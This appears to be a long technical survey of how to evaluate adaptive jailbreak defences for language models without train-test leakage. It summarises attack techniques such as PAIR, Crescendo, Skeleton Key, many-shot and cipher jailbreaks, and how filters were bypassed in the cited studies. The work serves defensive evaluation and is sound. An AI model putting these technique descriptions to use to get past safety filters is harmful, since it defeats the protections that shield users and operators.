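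Holding out exact text is the weakest option. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors that read a model's internal state, describes a published collection of attacks made with a method called SAA. The prompts all make the same request and differ mainly in a string of characters at the end, so removing exact copies would leave the collection intact. The researchers therefore built another set, with 850 different requests in the same template, and also tested the requests without the final string. A detector that catches the original prompts but misses the new ones has probably learned to recognise the request rather than the attack.

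### Ten techniques and 100 payloads

Imagine an evaluator who applies ten techniques to each of 100 payloads, then puts a random half of the 1,000 prompts in the training set and the rest in the test set. No prompt is in both. But each payload occurs in ten prompts, so a test prompt has a new payload only if the other nine versions also landed in the test set. The share of test prompts whose payload is also in the training set, under another technique, is therefore about

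1 − (1/2)⁹ = 511/512 ≈ 99.8%.

About one of the 500 test prompts has a new payload, so a defence that had learned a list of 100 forbidden subjects could score well on every technique that leaves the subject readable.

Adding attack techniques makes the problem worse. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a rule-based defence, uses 1,120 requests, each in 23 forms (22 attacks and the plain wording), for a total of 25,760 prompts. If someone split these prompts randomly in half, the chance that a given test prompt's request did not appear in the training half would be (1/2)²², or about one in four million.

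A grouped split prevents this leakage by assigning whole payloads, rather than individual prompts, to training or testing. The evaluator puts 50 payloads in training and 50 in testing, along with all ten versions of each. Both sides still have 500 prompts, but no payload appears in both. The AdaptiveGuard experiment avoided the same leakage by using each payload with only one technique.

All ten techniques are still on both sides, so the grouped split can't support a claim about new disguises. For that, the evaluator has to hold out techniques and payloads together:

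| | 50 training payloads | 50 new payloads |
|---|---|---|
| 5 training techniques | 250 prompts for training | 250 prompts, new payload only |
| 5 new techniques | 250 prompts, new technique only | 250 prompts, new in both |

The defence trains only on the first cell, and the last cell is the strictest test. The other two cells help explain a failure. If a defence catches 95% of prompts with a new payload, 60% with a new technique and 58% with both, its weakness is new techniques. If it catches 95%, 90% and 60%, it can handle a new payload or a new technique alone, but often fails when both are new.

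The stricter split halves the training data, and five techniques are a small sample of all possible disguises. Withholding one technique at a time leaves more training data. Each run trains on nine techniques applied to 50 payloads (450 prompts) and tests on the tenth technique applied to the other 50 payloads. An adaptive defence needs a separate stream for each withheld technique, as in the tests of Membrane.

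### Holding out whole datasets

Prompts collected from the internet don't divide neatly into categories, so evaluators often hold out entire datasets instead. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested how much this changes the results. He pooled 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts and trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. He measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random attack higher than a random benign prompt. Under ordinary cross-validation, which rotates random portions of the pooled data through the test set, the AUC was 0.996. When he held out one dataset at a time, it was 0.912, so the share of attack-benign pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. On three other models, the AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.165.

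One likely reason is that the classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five only benign prompts, so identifying one of these datasets was enough to determine the label. A second classifier, trained to identify a prompt's dataset, was right 96.6% of the time. But this may not explain the whole drop. Withholding a dataset also changes the payloads, techniques and labelling conventions, and when Fomin removed 14 features he had identified as shortcuts, the AUC barely changed.

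Holding out benign sources matters too. One of these sources was a collection of Enron office emails. The classifier accepted 99.2% of the emails it was tested on when others from the collection were in its training data. It accepted only 82.6% when the whole collection was withheld, flagging about one harmless email in six. This may be because many of the emails left in the training data contained attacks.

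Holding out a dataset doesn't necessarily hold out its contents. Many other collections reuse payloads from AdvBench, which supplied 520 of the 850 requests in the SAA experiment. An evaluator who withheld AdvBench but trained on the SAA attacks would still be testing on familiar payloads. Datasets can also resemble each other without sharing any text. Fomin found that his classifier caught 71% of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when he withheld one dataset at a time, but only 45% when he withheld both.

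The test set also needs enough benign prompts. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a sensible split, with four jailbreak sources for training and five others for testing. But about 97% of the test prompts are jailbreaks, so a filter that blocked everything would be about 97% accurate.

### RapidResponseBench

*Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) introduced RapidResponseBench, an early benchmark for defences that learn from a few observed attacks. It holds out payloads and variants, but not techniques. The defence sees examples of the familiar form of each of the six techniques, but not of the altered form.

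| Technique | Familiar form | Altered form |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request until it succeeds | Also translates words, misspells sensitive ones and inserts random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or Python script to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Tells the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also tells it to begin with an agreeable phrase |
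| Many-shot jailbreaking | Fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several messages | Encodes the messages in Base64 or leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking characters |
| Cipher | Uses a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes | Uses Morse code |

Peng and colleagues ran the attacks on three sets of 100 requests from AdvBench. One set produced the examples for training, another the familiar test attacks and the third the altered ones. No request was in more than one set. The protected models were GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each behind the filter Llama Guard 2. The five defences used the observed attacks in different ways:

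- Regex: a language model writes text patterns, and the system blocks any prompt that matches one.
- Guard fine-tuning: the experimenters train Llama Guard 2 on the attacks and on benign prompts.
- Embedding: a simple classifier learns to separate attacks from benign prompts by their numerical representations.
- Guard few-shot: the system shows Llama Guard 2 the five known attacks most similar to the incoming prompt.
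- Defence prompt: the system adds a generated reminder about safety to the user's prompt.

With one example per technique, guard fine-tuning worked best. It cut the attack success rate (ASR) more than 240-fold on familiar attacks and more than 15-fold on altered ones. Relative to their starting success rates, altered attacks were therefore about 16 times as likely to get through as familiar ones. The regex defence also cut the ASR on familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but its performance fell much further on altered ones.

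This is good evidence that one example can be enough for the defence to learn a technique and recognise it with new payloads. It is weaker evidence about new disguises, because the defence trained on all six techniques at once and some altered forms reuse parts of the others. For example, altered PAIR uses translations, misspellings and random characters, which are also standard steps in ReNeLLM. To get many-shot jailbreaking past the filter, Peng and colleagues added a sentence to each example in the prompt saying that the message was safe. If the original and altered forms both include that sentence, a filter could catch them by learning to recognise it. Withholding a technique completely, along with any others that share its components, would show how much the defence can generalise.

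The benign prompts weren't held out by source, since all five defences used WildChat prompts in training and the benchmark also measured refusals on WildChat. Guard fine-tuning hardly increased refusals, but Peng and colleagues caution that Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on WildChat, so part of this result may come from fitting the filter to that dataset. A bank or a hospital might see more refusals on its own users' prompts.

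### Generated examples can cross the split

Before training, Peng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B imitate each observed jailbreak with other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per technique. These extra examples accounted for much of the protection, lowering the average attack success rate after guard fine-tuning from 12% to about 1.3% across the familiar and altered attacks.

Generated examples need the same split as the originals. The generator puts a harmful request into an observed jailbreak from the training set, but the request itself might come from the test set. Peng and colleagues spread the attempts evenly over different harmful requests but don't specify which ones. If they used all 520 from AdvBench, the training data for each technique would contain about two attempts at every test request, and the train-test split of requests would have applied only to the observed examples.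 Leaving out the 200 test requests would have prevented this leak. Their released code should show which requests they used.

Holding out requests by their exact wording might not be enough. Peng and colleagues print, among their examples, two slightly different wordings of a request for instructions for making a bomb from household items. An exact text comparison would treat these as different payloads.

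Leakage can also come from the generator's training data. PAIR and ReNeLLM were public in 2023, so Llama-3.1-70B may have learned about them in training and used details missing from the single observed example. An operator facing a new technique would not have this advantage. The fairest test would use a technique devised after the generator's training cutoff.

It is safest to split the data before generating new prompts, and to generate them using only material from the training side. Each generated prompt should have a record of its sources, including the original jailbreak, the payload and the generator. If any of these belongs to the test side, so does the generated prompt.

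### Testing on threats that have already surfaced

Ming and colleagues train SESG, their production system, on generated examples and test it on real prompts, mostly from customer traffic. The test set excludes the examples that staff supply for each new threat.

The guardrail learned six threats in successive rounds. The table gives its F1 score on each threat just before and after the round of training on that threat.

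| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7% | 96.7% |
| False claims about national territory | 24.6% | 99.0% |
| Dangerous safety advice | 70.0% | 99.2% |
| Help with gambling | 60.0% | 98.6% |
| Role-play | 87.3% | 98.4% |
| Requests written as mathematics | 68.7% | 97.0% |

Only the first column measures performance on unseen threats. Earlier rounds helped only modestly with later ones. On the last five threats, the original guardrail averaged 55%, while the version in use just before each round averaged 62%.

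Ming and colleagues' choice of test prompts probably exaggerates the improvement. They describe the test sets as harmful prompts that the guardrail let through and benign ones that it wrongly flagged. That can't be true of every prompt, because the guardrail would then have an F1 of zero. But the more a test set over-represents the old version's mistakes, the worse that version will score than it would on a random sample of the same threat.

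These test sets do have the advantage that no novelty detector selected them. When Ming and colleagues ran AdaptiveGuard on the same threats, its detector never responded to the false territorial claims or the dangerous safety advice, so it didn't learn from them, and its F1 scores were 19% and 70%. Ming and colleagues were comparing it with their own system, but their result supports the earlier concern that AdaptiveGuard's test set left out the attacks its detector would miss.

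The main remaining risk is that the test prompts resemble the illustrations. Both can come from the same traffic, and one customer may send many versions of the same request. Ming and colleagues don't describe removing near-duplicates. The risk is greatest for new categories of harm, where language models imitate the illustrations instead of only deriving rewriting rules from them.

They also tested three of the threats with attacks reproduced from published papers, which don't depend on their own traffic. Just after the relevant rounds, the F1 scores on these were 94.0% for classical Chinese, 98.0% for role-play and 92.4% for mathematics, so much of the learning carried over. However, these sets contain no benign prompts, so false alarms are impossible and precision is always 100%. If R is the share of attacks caught, then F1 = 2R / (1 + R), and a score of 92.4% means the guardrail caught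 only about 86% of the mathematical attacks.

### Finding near-duplicates

A common way to find near-duplicates is to compare short runs of words. The evaluator lists every sequence of three consecutive words in each prompt, then calculates the Jaccard similarity of each pair of prompts, which is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. Pairs above a chosen threshold, such as 90%, count as duplicates.

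The method can be misleading when applied to whole jailbreaks. Suppose two prompts use the same 300-word template with different ten-word payloads in the middle. Each has 308 three-word sequences, of which 12 include part of the payload. The prompts share 296 of the 320 distinct sequences found in either one, for a similarity of 92.5%. The program would treat them as duplicates, although they ask for different things. Two role-plays that tell different stories to obtain the same secret could score close to zero.

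It is better to compare payloads with payloads and templates with templates. This is easy if the evaluator built the prompts and recorded their parts. For prompts collected elsewhere, a language model can extract the payload, and people can check a sample. Encoded prompts need decoding first, because comparing the visible characters can miss the overlap between similar prompts. For example, "Where is the cake?" in Base64 is V2hlcmUgaXMgdGhlIGNha2U/, and "Oh, where is the cake?" is T2gsIHdoZXJlIGlzIHRoZSBjYWtlPw==.

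Comparing words misses paraphrases. Embeddings, which represent texts with similar meanings by similar numbers, can find many of them. The right similarity threshold for counting two texts as duplicates varies between datasets, so the evaluator should read some of the pairs on either side of it. Each group of duplicates should then go entirely on one side of the split.

Withholding a whole dataset can still leave some of its prompts in the training data, because other datasets may contain copies of them. Fomin writes that withholding a dataset eliminates this leakage, but he found that 10.5% of his data were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign.

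### Rules for splitting by date

Researchers who classify malicious software faced the problem of dates earlier. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that studies often inflated their scores by testing classifiers in impossible situations, such as training on software from the future. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended *TESSERACT*, tested this on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They set three rules:

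1. Everything in the training set must be older than everything in the test set.
2. The malicious and harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates.
3. The share of malicious apps in the test set must match the share in actual use, which they put at about 10%.

Drebin, a well-known malware classifier, had an F1 score of 0.85 in cross-validation that randomly mixed apps from different dates. When it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years, its score was 0.47. In the random split, the training data usually included at least one member of each malware family, even families that appeared later. The smaller training set in the second test may also account for part of the drop.

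The third rule matters because F1 depends on the mix of malicious and benign test cases. A version of Drebin trained mainly on malicious apps had an F1 of 0.39 when 10% of the test apps were malicious, and 0.80 when 90% were.

Kan and colleagues also summarise performance over time with a score called AUT (area under time). It averages the scores for each pair of neighbouring months, then averages the results. Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give pair averages of 0.8 and 0.6, so the AUT is 0.7. An AUT taken over a long period can hide a decline. Drebin's AUT was 0.50 over four years, but 0.72 in the first year and 0.39 in the last.

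An adaptive defence satisfies the first rule within a dated stream if it predicts before updating, but the data or models used to build it may still come from a later date. Combining old jailbreaks with recent benign prompts is an easy way to break the second rule, and a filter could then separate the two by the products or events they mention. Drebin's 0.47 corresponds to the score of a frozen control, since Drebin did no further training after 2014. An adaptive version could learn from the 2015 apps before being tested on those from 2016.

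### A separate stream for tuning

Choosing a defence's settings on the test stream leaks information, as in the earlier example of the ten learning rates. The evaluator therefore needs a development stream, used only for tuning.

Kan and colleagues followed this principle when they chose what share of the training apps should be malicious. They reserved the last four months of the training period, tested different shares on those months and kept the best one. Over the four test years, this raised the AUT from 0.50 to 0.51 for Drebin and from 0.49 to 0.53 for a neural network. The improvements are small but credible, because the test years were not used to choose the share. For most models, however, Fomin used accuracy on the withheld datasets to choose which layer to read, so his results for those models are probably a little too high.

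A development stream should differ from the final one in the same ways that the final one differs from the training data. With ten techniques and 100 payloads, the evaluator could divide them like this:

| Use | Techniques | Payloads | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| Development stream | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| Final stream and hold-out set | 4 | 40 | 160 |

Keeping both techniques and payloads separate leaves only 340 of the 1,000 possible prompts. The evaluator runs the full prediction and updating process on the development stream once for each group of settings and picks the best group. The evaluator then resets the defence to its starting checkpoint, keeping the chosen settings but nothing it learned during tuning, and runs it on the final stream.

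SESG illustrates why the development stream should include techniques that are absent from training. Ming and colleagues give a new version of the guardrail extra training if its F1 on the latest threat is between 90% and 95%, or if its F1 on an earlier threat has fallen too far. They appear to make this decision using the same scores they report as test results. Reusing the scores probably had little effect on the result for classical Chinese, which rose from 92.7% to 96.7% after the extra training, because with 1,937 test prompts, chance would usually change the score by only about half a point.

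The extra training in the role-play round raised the guardrail's F1 on all five threats already in its training data, but lowered it from 73.2% to 68.7% on mathematical requests, which hadn't yet been added. Someone tuning the guardrail only on familiar threats would have seen only the improvement.

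## Starting checkpoints and fair baselines

A defence's final score depends on where it started as well as on what it learned. Suppose an evaluator wants to compare two update methods. If both begin from the same starting checkpoint and receive the same prompts in the same order, their scores are identical before the first update. Any later difference then comes from the updates, apart from random variation in training, which repeat runs can measure. If the two begin from different states, the gap at the end has two parts:

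final gap = gap at the start + difference in improvement

Suppose defence A's DSR rises from 60% to 90%, while defence B's rises from 20% to 85%. A finishes 5 points ahead only because it started 40 points ahead. Comparing their gains, 30 points for A and 65 for B, is also an unfair measure of learning, because A had only 40 points left to gain. Evaluators should therefore publish both defences' DSR curves, including the scores before the first update.

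Yang and colleagues ran one comparison from a truly shared checkpoint. They updated the same AdaptiveGuard model with LoRA and with full fine-tuning.

| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| DSR on held-out jailbreaks, average over ten waves | 99% | 100% |
| DSR in the worst wave | 90% | 100% |
| F1 on ordinary prompts, median | 85% | 80% |

Both runs started from the same weights, so the 5-point difference in F1 must come from the updates. That doesn't make LoRA the better method, because full fine-tuning usually works best with a lower learning rate than LoRA, and Yang and colleagues describe using the same set-up for both. Full fine-tuning's 80% is also about what a filter that blocked everything would score on these prompts, if F1 treats "unsafe" as the positive class. Full fine-tuning may have gone badly wrong at this setting.

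### Models that cannot share a checkpoint

For the comparison with Llama Guard, Yang and colleagues write that in each wave all models were "initialized from the same pre-trained checkpoint". This can't be literally true, because GPT-2 has 137 million parameters and its weights don't fit into a model with 1 billion or 8 billion. They presumably mean that each model restarted from its own checkpoint. That makes the waves comparable for any one model, but it doesn't make comparisons between different models fair.

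All three models received LoRA updates with the same settings, so the experiment compares starting models rather than update methods. AdaptiveGuard's faster adaptation may reflect differences in what the models knew at the start or in how well the settings suited them.

AdaptiveGuard's training gave it an advantage over Llama Guard. Yang and colleagues trained it on 19,138 prompts from Aegis, then took both the jailbreak payloads and the ordinary test prompts from other parts of the same dataset. Meta had trained Llama Guard on different data. After the updates, AdaptiveGuard's median F1 on the ordinary prompts was 85%, against 80% for the larger Llama Guard. This gap is weak evidence that AdaptiveGuard forgot less, because a model is likely to score well on prompts from the dataset it was trained on. AdaptiveGuard's own F1 changed by no more than 0.4 points during the updates, which is stronger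 evidence.

The choice of checkpoint may also have depended on the test prompts. Yang and colleagues trained AdaptiveGuard for ten passes through the data and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. If they calculated this loss on the Aegis validation set, they used the same 954 prompts to choose the checkpoint and later to test it. Choosing among ten similar versions would probably raise the score only slightly.

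Giving every model the same settings doesn't tune them all equally well. Every model had a LoRA rank of 32 and a learning rate of 0.0001, the rate Yang and colleagues had originally used to train AdaptiveGuard. At that rank, LoRA's correction has about 8% as many parameters as a typical GPT-2 matrix, but only 1.6% as many as a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, which is common in Llama models with 8 billion parameters. A higher learning rate might have let Llama Guard adapt as quickly as AdaptiveGuard. To find out, an evaluator could try the same number of learning rates for each model on a development stream and use the best rate for each.

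The evaluator could also train Llama Guard on the same Aegis prompts before the first wave, but the two systems would still differ in both model and update method. Separating those effects takes four runs, with each model updated once using LoRA and once using full fine-tuning.

### Knowledge gained before the first wave

A starting checkpoint may already contain information about attacks that the evaluator later presents as new. AdaptiveGuard's starting model, GPT-2, is unusually safe in this respect because OpenAI released it in 2019, before jailbreaks such as AIM and DAN existed. But Yang and colleagues also trained AdaptiveGuard on 17,176 prompts from the jailbreak dataset JailBreakV-28K to help its detector recognise unusual prompts. They then tested it on ten attack techniques that they treated as unknown, including AIM and DAN.

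In *JailBreakV*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe building a dataset from 2,000 harmful requests and several attack methods, including 78 jailbreak templates from real use. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, displays 100 sample rows (*JailBreakV 28K*; Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2024). At least three of them contain the AIM template, and at least two contain versions of DAN.

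Yang and colleagues don't specify which rows they used, but a random selection would almost certainly include AIM. Even if only 20 of the 28,000 rows contained that template, the chance of missing all of them would be about six in a billion. Some of the 17,176 prompts must also be duplicates, because Luo and colleagues made 20,000 of the rows by pairing each of 5,000 text prompts with four different images, and the other 8,000 rows are attacks that work mainly through images. A guardrail that reads only text may therefore have trained on the same AIM prompt several times.

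This leak is limited because the JailBreakV prompts contributed only to the training objective that pushes the model's confidence scores for jailbreaks away from its scores for ordinary prompts, not to the one that trains it to label prompts safe or unsafe. The model could learn from them that AIM prompts are unusual, but not directly that they are unsafe, although both objectives adjust the same weights.

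The claim that the detector recognises unknown jailbreaks is the most affected. Its average recall hardly depends on the AIM and DAN prompts, which made up 210 of the 1,050 test prompts. The detector flagged 992 prompts in total. Even if those included all 210 from AIM and DAN, it still flagged 782 of the other 840, or 93%.

Earlier exposure might have had more effect on the speed of adaptation. AdaptiveGuard learned the AIM template faster than Base64 and Zulu, which are not among the methods that Luo and colleagues list. Earlier exposure to AIM could explain the difference, as could the wording that AIM prompts share. Retraining AdaptiveGuard without the AIM and DAN rows, then repeating those two waves, would show how much the earlier exposure helped.

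#### What a drop on new prompts can prove

Evaluators usually can't inspect a published guardrail's training data, so they look for indirect signs that it contained the test prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories, with 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that public prompts may have been in the training data, but acknowledges that the drop can't prove it.

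Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that allows nearly every prompt classifies the harmless ones correctly, so its accuracy is higher on the public set. The last two columns show estimates for harmful prompts alone, calculated from Young's totals. The ranges cover every possible result on the 10 harmless new prompts.

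| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91% | 34% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 87% | 42% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 51% | 25% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B (IBM) | 56% | 50% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama Guard's apparent 26-point drop largely disappears. It caught about one in five harmful prompts, whether public or new. The drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard remain large.

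Those drops still don't necessarily mean that the developers trained on the benchmarks. The new prompts are a different kind of attack, and many present a harmful request as business or research. In one, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get into a company's vendor database. A guardrail could reasonably allow that question even if its developers had never trained it on a benchmark. Young also acknowledges a possible bias towards styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed.

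Publication alone does not make a jailbreak easy to catch. On average, the ten guardrails misclassified 57% of the prompts in a public collection of jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023. A stronger test for contamination would pair each public prompt with a new one of the same style and difficulty. If a guardrail caught many more of the public prompts than the new ones, contamination would be the most likely explanation.

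#### GuardrailAgent and the missing cut-off date

A defence that automatically collects new attack papers and datasets needs a cut-off date earlier than the publication of the attacks it is tested on. *GuardrailAgent* sets none for its main results. Before the tests, its system had stored summaries of 30 papers that first appeared between July 2023 and August 2025, along with about 2,400 prompts. The papers include those that introduced GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, four of the attacks in the test. The prompts include examples of GCG and PAIR, as well as the public collection that *GuardrailAgent* cites as its source for AIM.

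The overall detection rate of 93.9% therefore measures protection against known attacks. That is reasonable to report for a product meant to keep up with published research, but it isn't evidence about unpublished attacks. Even with a summary of the PAIR method and stored examples, the system detected only 76% of the PAIR prompts aimed at one of the three protected models.

A fairer test would set a separate cut-off date for each attack. The TAP paper appeared on 4 December 2023, so for that attack the system could use only the seven earlier papers in its collection, and only prompts published before that date. One of the seven describes PAIR, a close relative of TAP, but including it is legitimate because an operator could have known about PAIR by then. The test would also need an older language model, because the one that runs the system, GPT-4.1-mini, dates from 2025 and may have been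 trained on text about TAP.

One experiment in the paper comes close to this design. The researchers filled the stores in 30 stages, adding papers in date order, and the system matched the baseline defences after one or two stages. This is encouraging because the stores can have held only a few papers by then. But the paper gives no date order for the prompts, so the first batches may have contained examples of the tested attacks. Separate results for each attack, before and after its paper entered the store, would be more informative.

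### Resetting or carrying over

With the checkpoint fixed, the evaluator has to decide whether to return to it before every wave. The two designs answer different questions.

| | Reset before each wave | Carry one state through all waves |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How quickly does the released defence learn this technique? | How well does the defence work after a long series of attacks? |
| Effect of earlier waves | None | Included in every later score |
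| Effect of the order | None | May be large, so the evaluator needs several orders |
| Forgetting it can reveal | Loss of the original training | Also loss of what earlier waves taught |

Resetting makes it easier to attribute a result to a particular wave. Carrying the state forward is more realistic, but a high score in the fifth wave may come from any of the first five. The evaluator can separate the effects of the waves by testing the carried state just before each one begins.

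Suppose the original checkpoint catches 20% of the fifth technique's held-out prompts. The defence catches 50% after the first four waves and 95% after the fifth, so the first four waves contributed 30 percentage points and the fifth contributed 45. Also running the fifth wave from the original checkpoint would show whether earlier experience made the defence learn faster.

A reset has to restore the entire defence state, not only the weights. This includes clearing the optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights, because common optimisers keep running averages of earlier updates. If these averages survive, the previous wave can still influence the next one even after the weights are restored.

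An evaluation that carries the updated model forward can still omit the effect of those updates on detection. In their run without resets, Yang and colleagues used update prompts that AdaptiveGuard's original detector had already flagged. A deployed detector would use the current model's representations, which the LoRA updates change, so it might select different prompts by the tenth wave. A full test would run the detector again on each prompt as it arrives.

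### Controls

A frozen control shows whether updating helps. Testing whether a sophisticated update method was necessary also requires running several simpler defences on the same stream.

| Control | How to build it | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen control | Use the same checkpoint with updating switched off | Whether updating helps at all |
| Simple retraining | After each wave, retrain the original checkpoint on all past data | Whether the new update method improves on the obvious one |
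| Memoriser | Store every attack after classifying it, and block close matches | Whether the defence learned more than familiar wording |
| Always-refuse filter | Block every prompt | Whether the score penalises refusing everyone |
| True-label run | Give the same defence the correct label after each prediction | How much protection the defence loses to wrong labels |

Imagine that an evaluator runs all of these and gets the following results:

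| Defence | Jailbreaks caught | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen control | 40% | 2% |
| Memoriser | 80% | 3% |
| Simple retraining | 91% | 4% |
| New defence | 90% | 4% |
| New defence with true labels | 93% | 3% |
| Always-refuse filter | 100% | 100% |

The new defence catches 50 points more than the frozen control, but that comparison alone is misleading, because the memoriser achieves 40 of those points and simple retraining does slightly better than the new defence. The best remaining argument for the new defence would be that it needs less computation. Over ten waves of 100 attacks, retraining on all attacks so far after each wave means processing 100 + 200 + … + 1,000 = 5,500 attacks, even with a single pass each time, while a method that learns from each attack once processes 1,000.

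The memoriser is an especially important control for template attacks. In one experiment, *GuardrailAgent* started with empty stores and no access to outside sources, and added only attacks that its input check missed and its output check caught. Matching new prompts against these few examples was enough to detect nearly all AIM, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz prompts. Detection was much weaker for PAIR and TAP, which vary their prompts more.

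The true-label run gives an approximate upper limit for one update method, and another method might exceed it. Every update prompt in the main AdaptiveGuard experiment had the correct label, so the results belong in the true-label row of the table rather than the row for a deployed defence.

### Matching the budgets

Two defences tested on the same stream can still receive very different amounts of help. If the evaluator can't give both defences the same amount of a resource, the experiment's report should state how much each one used.

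| Resource | What to match or report |
|---|---|
| Update examples | The number of harmful and benign prompts, including any used before the stream |
| Labels | How many the defence received, and who or what supplied them |
| Generated data | The number of generated prompts, the generator and its source material |
| Compute | Time and memory for each update and each prediction |
| Delay | The time, and number of prompts, between an attack and the resulting protection |
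| Tuning effort | The number of settings tried for each defence, including the baselines |
| Benign refusal threshold | The FRR at the chosen threshold, before and after the updates |

Choi and colleagues fill their defence's memory with what they call 80 samples from HarmBench, but each sample is a harmful-benign pair, so the memory learns from 160 interactions. They freeze the memory for their main comparison with static guardrails and use a guard model about the same size as Llama Guard 3. This controls for model size and prevents learning during the test, but the memory has already learned from the benchmark's development portion. Fine-tuning Llama Guard on the same 160 interactions would show how much of the advantage comes from the memory design rather than from the examples.

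Generated data can create a much larger difference that is easy to miss. The production system that Ming and colleagues describe turns 30 or more illustrations into about 4,000 training examples. A rival that trains only on those illustrations gets the same human input but far less data. The evaluator could give both defences the generated examples to compare the update methods, or let each generate its own to compare the complete systems.

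The ranking can also depend on which resource the evaluator matches. Two updates of AdaptiveGuard take 1.2 seconds and four updates of the larger Llama Guard take 8.2 seconds, so a twofold difference in prompts becomes nearly a sevenfold difference in time. The number of prompts matters more to the operator when attacks are rare, but if attacks arrive every minute, a defence that needs an hour to retrain lets through 60 that a faster one might have stopped, even if both are equally accurate afterwards.

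Predictions also take time and compute. GuardrailAgent's input check takes 6.8 seconds on average and processes about 8,500 tokens (short pieces of text) for each prompt, while AdaptiveGuard classifies a prompt in about 0.01 seconds. The measurements come from different set-ups, but the gap is large enough to determine which system an operator could use in a live chat.

Poorly tuned baselines can make a new defence look better than it is. Young tested five of the guardrails with seven different instruction templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1 point, but accuracy for ShieldGemma-2B, a small guardrail from Google, ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Google's own template gave 63.2%. An evaluator who tried seven templates for a new defence and only one for ShieldGemma could create a gap of 20 points even if the two were equally good.

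Defences need to be compared at the same refusal rate on benign prompts, because almost any classifier can catch more attacks by blocking more prompts. GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged 1.6% of benign prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, the strongest baseline in the same experiment. Llama Guard 4 might therefore have caught more than its reported 72% of attacks if it had been set to block more prompts. Before the stream begins, the evaluator can use separate benign prompts to set each threshold so that every defence refuses, say, 1% of them, and then leave the thresholds unchanged.

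Updates may shift the FRR even if the threshold stays the same, so the evaluator needs to measure the FRR again afterwards. A defence may adjust its own threshold during the stream, but any labelled benign prompts it uses for this count towards its budget. With 1,000 benign test prompts, an FRR of 1% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so smaller differences between defences could easily be due to chance.

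## Where the update labels come from

An evaluation can give the defence information that no operator would have, even if it uses the right checkpoint and classifies every prompt before updating. A benchmark records which prompts are harmful, so the simplest test program passes that label to the defence after each prediction. A deployed system has no such record. If it receives a long message in Zulu that may or may not contain a harmful request, a person or an automated system has to judge the message before the defence can learn from it, and that judgement may be late or wrong.

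| Source of the label | Typical errors | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| True labels from the benchmark | Only the benchmark's own mistakes | None |
| The defence's own predictions | Every mistake the defence already makes | None |
| A reviewer model | Kinds of harm it doesn't recognise, and harmless prompts it labels unsafe | Seconds |
| Human review | Disagreement over borderline prompts, and no labels for prompts that nobody selects | Hours to weeks |
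| A novelty detector | Unfamiliar but harmless prompts, and attacks that resemble familiar ones | None, or several prompts if it looks for a pattern |

Human review is usually the most trusted substitute for true labels, but it doesn't scale. Piet and colleagues call labelling every prompt by hand infeasible, although one person could read the prompts in their own dataset, which contains only about 550 a week. At one minute per prompt, a service that receives a million prompts a day would need nearly 17,000 hours of reading a day. Reviewers therefore see only a selection of prompts, and if they see only those the defence flagged, the attacks it missed never get a label.

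Human raters also disagree. Choi and colleagues had three members of their own team rate 100 of the benign requests they had written as counterparts to harmful ones. None was rated harmful by a majority, but four received at least one rating at or above the midpoint of the five-point harm scale. Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.56 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), partly because nearly all the ratings fell in one category.

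A novelty detector measures how unfamiliar a prompt is, which is a poor guide to whether it is harmful. In the earlier example of 10,000 prompts, AdaptiveGuard's detector would flag about 95 jailbreaks and 340 other prompts. If those 340 were harmless and the system labelled everything it flagged "unsafe", 78% of the labels would be wrong. If a reviewer model that was right 95% of the time labelled the flagged prompts instead, it would mark about 90 of the jailbreaks and 17 of the harmless prompts "unsafe", and 16% of those labels would be wrong.

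### Labels that arrive late

Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, call the time between an item and its label the verification latency. If every label arrives d prompts late, the test runs as follows:

1. At step t, the defence classifies x_t under state S_t, and the evaluator records the prediction. The defence stores the prompt without a label.
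2. The defence classifies the next d prompts without having learned from x_t.
3. After it has classified the last of these, at step t + d, the label for x_t arrives. Only then does the defence update: S_(t+d+1) = U(S_(t+d), x_t, feedback on x_t).

With d = 3, the first label affects the fifth prediction:

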